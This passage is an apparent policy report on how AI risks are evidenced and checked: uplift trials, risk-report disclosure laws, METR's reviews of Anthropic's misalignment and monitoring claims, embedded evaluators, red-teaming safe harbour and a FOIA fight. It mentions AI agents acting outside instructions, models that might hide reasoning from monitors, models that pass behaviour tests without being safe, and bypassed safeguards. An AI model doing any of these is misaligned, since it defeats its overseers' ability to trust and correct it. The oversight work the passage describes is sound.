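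Studies done on computers have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. These results are compatible with Active Site's, because writing a good plan is different from carrying it out. But the measured effect depends so much on the task that a developer could choose a laboratory test to get a low figure, or a written test to advertise its model.

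Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined it. Such underuse is a problem for any trial meant to set an upper limit on danger, because real attackers may be more persistent or may use better tools that others later build on the model.

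In cybersecurity, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the British institute with 157 people. The trial set three complete attacks, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, so the trial measured uplift with at least some safeguards working. That is useful for predicting ordinary misuse, but less useful for a case like Fable 5's, where the question was what the model could do once its safeguards were bypassed.

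Trials like these are too slow for most release decisions. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial occupied four people for more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to one of its leaders, writing for METR (2026). The METR post proposes running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks to cover the models in between. This only works if the benchmarks predict what happens in a laboratory. A group at the University of Virginia received $3.4 million in October to study whether they do, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

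Testers did not need a trial of this kind to compare Fable 5 with other models in June. Using tasks prepared in advance, they could have given each model several hundred tasks within days, without recruiting anyone.

### How much proof before acting

If officials can act only after a trial with hundreds of participants, they may always be too late. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2024.

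Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should rest on scientific evidence and also help produce it. In an earlier version, posted online in 2024, they wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They also called for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what already exists.

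Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a reply to the earlier version, that a high standard of proof favours delay. Companies decide what to disclose, so the public evidence is biased in their favour. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. A clean record can also mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while they delayed regulation. Casper and colleagues added that five of the earlier version's 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not make the article's argument wrong.

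Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a model, for example by banning its release, while process rules govern how the developer does it, for example by requiring a risk assessment or an incident report. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

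Seen this way, the two groups' positions are fairly close. The *Science* article calls for policy that generates evidence, and Bommasani also helped write STREAM. Neither side offers much support for the June order, a highly substantive rule issued without published evidence. The demands for published criteria and fuller reports concern process, so critics can reasonably make them without first proving that any model is dangerous.

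Casper and colleagues are a little too relaxed about the cost of process rules. They are probably right that the downside of registering a model is practically negligible. But requiring a $1.9 million trial for every new model would seriously burden a small laboratory and might leave only the largest companies in the field.

The strength of evidence needed also depends on how easily a decision can be reversed. In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety classification, partly because of its own uplift trials, as Zhang and colleagues recount. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists the result as a 2.53-fold improvement, supported only by descriptive statistics. This was weak scientific evidence, but it was enough to justify adding safeguards, because the company could loosen them later if the figure turned out to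 be wrong. Shutting down a product for all its users requires stronger evidence. By the same reasoning, the evidence of safety should be strongest before a developer publishes a model's weights.

Even perfect evidence of risk would not settle how much danger is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken this decision for themselves, although it belongs to the public. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy an engineer's job ends with measuring the risk. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit equal to the risks people accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people, which gave elected representatives and regulators a definite figure to debate.

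The worked example supports this division of labour, because a good test can establish that a model's uplift is between 11 and 29 points but not that 10 points is the most a society should tolerate. The argument also applies to officials who set a threshold without publishing it, as under Executive Order 14409.

Starr's methods are harder to apply to AI than his principle. Safety engineers grade a protective system by how often it fails when needed, and one that works between 99% and 99.9% of the time falls in the second of their four grades. This grading does not fit Anthropic's repaired classifier, which blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, because an attacker, unlike a faulty valve, looks for a way around the safety system. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. There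 is also no long accident record from which to estimate deaths per million. Legislators could still set the acceptable level of uplift for a few serious dangers and leave the design of the tests to specialists.

Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military AI, are sceptical of all general capability tests. They point out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. This is a good objection to using puzzle scores as proof that a model is fit for a weapons system. It has less force against uplift trials, which specify a user, a task and a type of harm.

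### International scientific panels

Governments and legislators who cannot judge such studies themselves can consult standing groups of scientists. Three international groups cover AI, and they differ a good deal in what they are allowed to see.

| Body | Who appoints it | What evidence it may see | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; about 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated an advisory panel | Mainly published research; it cannot demand documents | A regular review of the science, without policy recommendations |
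| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The General Assembly appoints 40 experts whom the Secretary-General recommends | Existing research on non-military AI; it cannot demand documents | A yearly summary for governments |
| EU scientific panel of independent experts | The European Commission selects up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers | Published research, plus information that the Commission requests from developers on its behalf | Advice to the EU AI Office and formal alerts about dangerous models |

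The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. It works like a very large literature review and can influence which questions researchers take up. Hong and colleagues cite the 2026 edition to support the claim that too few studies have checked whether benchmark results carry over to real laboratories.

A review of published research would omit unpublished work, including Amazon's paper on Fable 5 and most of CAISI's roughly 40 evaluations. The UN panel has the same problem, and its terms also exclude military uses, which are a large part of what worried American officials in June. Neither the review nor the panel could have advised on an emergency order within days. They are more useful beforehand, when they can help governments decide which kinds of test to trust.

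The EU's panel has more power. Under the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint some of its members to evaluate a model directly. But the Commission decides whether to do either, and confidentiality rules limit what the experts may publish. None of the three panels has a right to see the NSA's classified benchmark.

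*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the machine learning profession build this consensus itself, with a leading role for NeurIPS, one of its largest conferences. Casper and colleagues note, as a reason for caution, that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference.

Independent review is difficult to arrange even when no companies are involved, because few people do this work. Luca Righetti is the corresponding author of STREAM and a senior author of the Active Site trial. Staff of the non-profit SecureBio helped write STREAM, worked on Zhang's study and took part in the reanalysis of Active Site's results. There is no sign that these overlaps biased the work, and the reanalysis was quite critical. But a government that wants reviewers with no connection to the study they are reviewing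 will have few to choose from.

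## Company risk reports and the outsiders who check them

Few people can review a risk assessment from the inside, so everyone else relies on what developers publish. Until recently, developers decided for themselves how much that would be. California began requiring the largest developers to publish safety documents in January 2026, New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027, and the EU has a code of practice. None of these rules gives the public all the evidence behind a release, so the public still depends heavily on the few outsiders who see more.

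### What developers must publish

California's law, SB 53, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, the companies must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators.

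The company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those grounds are about as broad as the ones Khan criticised in OpenAI's proposal. But California requires the company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare the redacted and full versions, although no official does so routinely.

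Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The public does not receive this summary. A developer may use a model for its own research long before releasing it, so a report published at release can come too late.

The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, and it is a smaller share for the leading laboratories, which are much larger.

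Since a company must follow whatever framework it publishes, it has a reason to promise little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has accused Anthropic of doing this. Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its older Responsible Scaling Policy, and Calvin says the new document has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. A company can sensibly avoid turning every internal plan into a legal duty, but as a result the state enforces the weaker of the two documents.

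New York's RAISE Act imposes similar publication duties on developers above the same revenue threshold. Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors check only whether a company keeps its own promises, a lax company that promised less can get the same clean result as a cautious one.

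The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, relies more on officials. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, but Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Officials can therefore read much more than they can in California, though the public may get less.

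Signatories to the Code must also have independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, but it also makes that shortage a legal excuse for skipping outside evaluation.

These laws have not yet made the industry open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, was published that December, before SB 53 took effect. It scored 13 companies, giving one point for each of 100 items they disclosed, such as their sources of training data, the computing power they used and how people use their models. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some of the items. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney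 each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether its models are safe or its reasoning is sound. IBM's models are not among the most dangerous, so it has less to hide. A company could also publish a good risk report while disclosing nothing about its training data. Someone has to read the whole report, including the parts the public cannot see, to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

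### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers several dangers. One of them is misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues in eight claims that catastrophic harm from this is unlikely. Four of them carry most of the weight:

- Its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the skills to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
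- The misalignment it already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Its models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment, present in all their behaviour, that Anthropic has failed to find.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and restrictions on what it can reach would probably help to stop it.

In the report, Claude, the model family under assessment, reviews this argument. Anthropic also showed METR the internal version of the report, including material withheld from the public version, to get a more independent opinion.

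METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but disagreed about why. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

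This agreement is less reassuring than it first appears. Limited ability is a reason for calm only until the next model or the one after it, since Anthropic is trying hard to make its models more capable. Good monitoring, by contrast, might keep working on a stronger model.

The withheld material made the reviewers more worried, because it included examples that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the redacted report would therefore have overrated one of the main safeguards. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold each example, but the redactions made the company look better, and the public could have learned this only from someone who had read both versions.

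Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledged that their review was "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's report and did not examine the models or the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers did not change any conclusion after Anthropic commented on the draft.

In May, METR (2026) had already reached a similarly mixed judgment on Anthropic's argument that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, the wording of its questions, and the counting of one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of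 the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published reviews of both the original and the anticipated changes. Outside review can therefore improve a report even when the reviewer cannot require changes.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

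In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the support for it. The risk may really have been low and Anthropic may have argued for that badly, or METR may have found it easier to criticise a company's method than to announce that its models are dangerous. Three reviews of one company are too few to tell which explanation is right, though a timid reviewer would be unlikely to write "far from adequate".

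### The letter on embedded evaluators

The October review's terms were already out of date when it appeared. In September, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, Amodei called for slowing AI development and promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. People in the field call these evaluators "embedded" because they work inside the company.

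On September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published conditions for these arrangements. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Their letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), addresses all frontier companies. It sets five conditions:

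1. Evaluators must be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier company may own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company should take in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
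3. Evaluators must be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They must be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact findings only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. The company must not retaliate over reasonable methods or unflattering findings. This includes protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after bad news.
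5. Evaluators must get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including its systems, data, tools and offices, and private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is. Daniel Kokotajlo has published forecasts in which AI takes over within years, while the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly. Many of the others lead organisations, including Transluce and FAR.AI, that companies might hire as evaluators, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. But some of the conditions, such as the ban on other business with the companies, would cost them money.

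The idea was popular with the companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also said he supported it, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The companies responded to the actual conditions later, in the terms they agreed with evaluators.

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models.

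OpenAI followed on November 16 with four evaluators: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internal workings). Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state specific safety claims and that evaluators then try to verify or falsify them. Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A single confirmed example in the company's records could disprove the third claim.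 The fourth is harder to test because the evaluators have to imagine what a model might hide. Readers will know which claims Apollo tested, which is often unclear when an evaluator reports only that a risk is "low".

ARI's *After Mythos* recommends that developers prepare similar arguments, called "safety cases", before release. A safety case is a structured argument that states a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions and doubts that remain. Energy and aviation companies have long used them.

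### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be only partly independent. METR, for example, can write what it likes about Anthropic but cannot make the company give it access. The table compares what the letter's signatories asked for with the main terms of two of the agreements.

| Part | The September letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Several evaluators, with no ownership ties or other major business | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo |
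| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged staff | Company laptops, offices and tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Time | No minimum | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months, with a team of six |
| Editing | Evaluator has editorial control; limited redactions | No veto; redactions only in preset categories | OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not simply because it is unfavourable |

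Both companies picked their own examiners. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, which is close to the letter's first condition. Accenture is a doubtful fit because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude, which looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the signatories wanted to rule out. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be useful, but it isn't a check on the company.

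METR's access differs between the two companies, though both arrangements are described as "embedded". At Anthropic, staff are supposed to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, METR's first alignment assessment covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the assessment would not cover a problem in a different one. The narrower scope also has an advantage, because six people with access to everything may not examine any of it thoroughly.

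Four months is long by the standards of pre-release testing but short compared with the time a developer takes to change its training methods. The letter sets no minimum period of access, which seems an oversight, since a company could grant perfect access for only a week.

The terms on editing have improved most. In October Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's review. Anthropic may still redact some categories of information, including customers' data, attorney-client privileged material, and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

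Even so, those categories covered a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

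METR had to leave out much less from its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported that, with a few marked exceptions, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. Deeper access seems to give the evaluator more evidence that the company wants to keep secret, so the public gets a better-informed verdict but a smaller share of the reasons for it.

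OpenAI's terms contain a different restriction. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip presented as fact, but it also gives the company some control over what may be the most revealing source, a researcher who knows that a test went badly and has no document to prove it.

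A company can retaliate against an evaluator without suing, by not renewing the arrangement. SE Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and this is the main flaw in Anthropic's comparison with bank regulators who station examiners inside large banks. A bank cannot send its examiners home because it dislikes their report. Until a law gives evaluators a similar right to stay, critics have to rely on the threat of bad publicity to deter companies from removing evaluators. The publicity would probably be considerable for Anthropic or OpenAI this year, but a less prominent company could let a contract lapse without anyone noticing.

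### Legal safe harbour

Unlike embedded evaluators, many people who test AI systems haven't been invited by the company, and they take a different risk. For example, a university researcher might try thousands of prompts to learn whether a chatbot will help someone build a bomb. The prompts look just like misuse, so the company may close the researcher's account. It might also sue for breach of its terms of use or under computer-crime law.

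In March 2024, more than 100 experts signed an open letter saying that companies' terms were curbing independent safety research, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). The signatories, including Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and journalist Julia Angwin, wanted to avoid repeating the history of social media, where companies often kept independent researchers at a distance.

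In the accompanying proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask companies to make two promises to researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws responsibly. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue these researchers, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that work. Because a company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one, the team suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, and that companies provide an independent review of suspensions.

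The second promise matters as much as the first, because a researcher with no account can't test a closed model even if no one is suing. The US Copyright Office made a similar point in October 2024, when it declined to recommend exempting AI research from the federal ban on getting around digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which a copyright exemption would not change.

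In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues proposed handling flaws in AI models more like ordinary software security flaws. They called for standard forms for reporting flaws, programmes in which companies accept such reports and protect the people who send them, and a way to pass on flaws that affect several companies' models. A method of bypassing one model's safeguards often works on others, so telling one developer may not be enough.

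The September letter revives the legal part of the safe harbour, but only for evaluators a company has already admitted. Its signatories say that embedded evaluation should complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it. There is some risk that it will replace it, because a company with six respected evaluators in its offices can more easily argue that it does not need findings from anyone else. Yet independent researchers are freer to study dangers that neither the company nor its chosen evaluators thought of.

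### Trade secrets, theft and a shortage of evaluators

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, including how much computing power it uses. Its solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why this may not be enough. A financial auditor applies settled rules, so readers can trust the verdict without seeing every receipt. AI has no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on a test of good behaviour may only have learned to pass it. Verifying a company's safety therefore means relying on someone's judgement, and Cotra doubts that a field can develop standards from opaque judgements. METR's November assessment supports this view. It said that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible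 interpretations, which is when other experts would most want to see the evidence and argue about it.

As a compromise, a company could publish sensitive figures after a year or two, when they are less useful to competitors. It could also show the full evidence to a second evaluator who had no part in the first assessment, and let that evaluator publish any disagreement, as the letter's second condition envisages. The public would then learn whether the two evaluators agreed, though this would not settle every dispute.

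Giving outsiders the access of privileged employees also raises the risk of theft, because it creates more people whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe, threaten or hack. Having evaluators use company laptops and offices reduces this risk, since they do not have to take a model's weights anywhere, and six more people are a small addition to a staff of thousands. A more unusual risk is that one careless METR employee might carry a company's secrets to its main competitor, since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Separate teams for each company would help, but they would require more people.

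Few outsiders are qualified to check the companies' work. According to an August commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies that build the models. Its author hopes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would have outside experts assess companies' safety frameworks, would create a market for independent checking and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That seems plausible over several years, but it cannot supply experienced evaluators in time for the next few models. Outside checking faces other difficulties too. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also described doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

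The shortage makes the last objection harder to answer, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies, made friends there, or been funded by the same donors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges compares this with accountancy, where living with or dating the people under audit would generally disqualify an auditor.

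*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had similar ties to them. He also uses METR's own rule to criticise it, asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment.

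The Forum has written conflict-of-interest rules in a standard called AEF-1, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. A second post by Bak-Coleman (2026), *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists gaps in the rules. They cover current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating a well-paid job with a company while deciding how harshly to write about it. They also let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

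Bak-Coleman's charts of who funded or employed whom show connections but not influence, and METR's published reviews are much tougher than a captured evaluator's would probably be. But his argument is partly about appearances, and that part is hard to refute. Readers who cannot see the redacted evidence have only the evaluator's reputation to go on, so a conflict of interest that would be minor in an open scientific debate becomes serious.

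The gaps on jobs are easy to close. Evaluators could agree not to join a company for a year or two after assessing it, and to disclose any offer they receive in the meantime. Problems with money and access are harder to fix with promises, since the company would still choose whom to invite back. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a fee on all large developers. Amodei's comparison with banking would then be much more accurate, though the government would gain influence over the evaluators and have to disclose its own conflicts. After June, Anthropic might not consider officials more neutral.

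## Classified and withheld evidence

Developers can let outside evaluators see some of their confidential information, but the American government's own assessments are harder to obtain. In June officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. To get an unpublished document from a federal agency, people usually have to request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 law that does not require them to give a reason.

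### How a request works

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers agencies but not the president's closest staff. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Cairncross heads, counts as an agency and takes FOIA requests. According to its *FOIA and Legal*, ONCD does not process requests for the White House Office, a separate part of the president's staff. The public has no right under FOIA to request a document that only the White House Office holds.

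An agency has 20 working days to answer a FOIA request and ten days to decide whether to expedite an urgent one. Waits are often far longer. The backlog of requests across the government reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is also new to handling requests, and proposed its first rules for doing so in March 2026, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). From April to June it received only 13 requests and processed 110, but it still had a backlog of 144, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026).

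An agency can withhold only material that fits one of nine exemptions. Four of them matter here:

- **Exemption 1** covers national-security information that officials have properly classified.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another law specifically tells agencies to withhold.
- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential business information that came from outside the government.
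- **Exemption 5** covers internal documents that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, such as legal advice, staff advice given before a decision, and communications with the president and close advisers.

The agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the withheld material. If two paragraphs of a ten-page report are classified, it should black them out and release the rest.

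A requester who gets nothing can sue, and the agency then has to justify each exemption. But requesters can't easily challenge an exemption for a document they have never seen. In 1973, in a case brought by the law professor Robert Vaughn, the federal appeals court in Washington told agencies to list the records they withhold and explain why each is exempt. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index. If the index is too vague, the judge can read the records in private.

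The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that judges could not inspect classified records to decide whether the government had to release them, and Congress changed the law to allow it the next year. Judges have used the power cautiously because they generally accept that officials know more about what would harm national security. In 2012 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a classified paper about trade negotiations that had collapsed years before, but the appeals court reversed the decision in 2013.

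### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent nearly identical requests to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and BIS, the export-control bureau. It asked for the text of the voluntary framework, the names of the participants and the framework's legal authority. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse announced in July through which the government and companies coordinate fixes for software flaws. Protect Democracy (2026) asked in advance for a Vaughn index and an explanation of any passages that an agency could not separate.

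According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), ONCD responded to the group's request on August 17, saying it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. BIS and the Treasury did not reply in time, and the science office said the group had to submit the request another way. The group sued all four on September 1. It said it wanted only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmark or the threshold.

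The group also requested a preliminary injunction, an early court order, to get the records sooner. Protect Democracy's proposed order (2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to produce the records, or an index, by September 30. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that the request was urgent because new models were already going through the review and California's legislators were writing AI standards without having seen the federal ones. It added that Congress soon had to decide whether to renew the legal protections that companies rely on when they share information with GOLD EAGLE.

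In a joint report that the two sides filed with the court on September 15, the group narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the terms officials had given AI companies for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the sides reached an agreement that month, and that the administration still declined to produce the key documents afterwards.

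The refusal came on Friday, October 30. ONCD, answering for all four defendants, said that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, that all of them were exempt, and that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Protect Democracy posted the letter and index on its website. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through them entry by entry:

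| Records | Pages | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages (emails and one Commerce letter) telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have a model before its release | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

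As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

Although every record in it is secret, the index shows that the framework so many people have asked to see is only seven pages long. Officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the practice came before the written rules. The only record ONCD offered on legal authority is a draft from nine days before the president signed the order. Either nobody has since written down which law supports the two programmes, or the search missed the record. The index lists no record that ONCD described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

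### An "unclassified" framework

In August, a White House official described the framework as unclassified. By the end of October, the government was withholding it partly under Exemption 1, which applies only to properly classified records.

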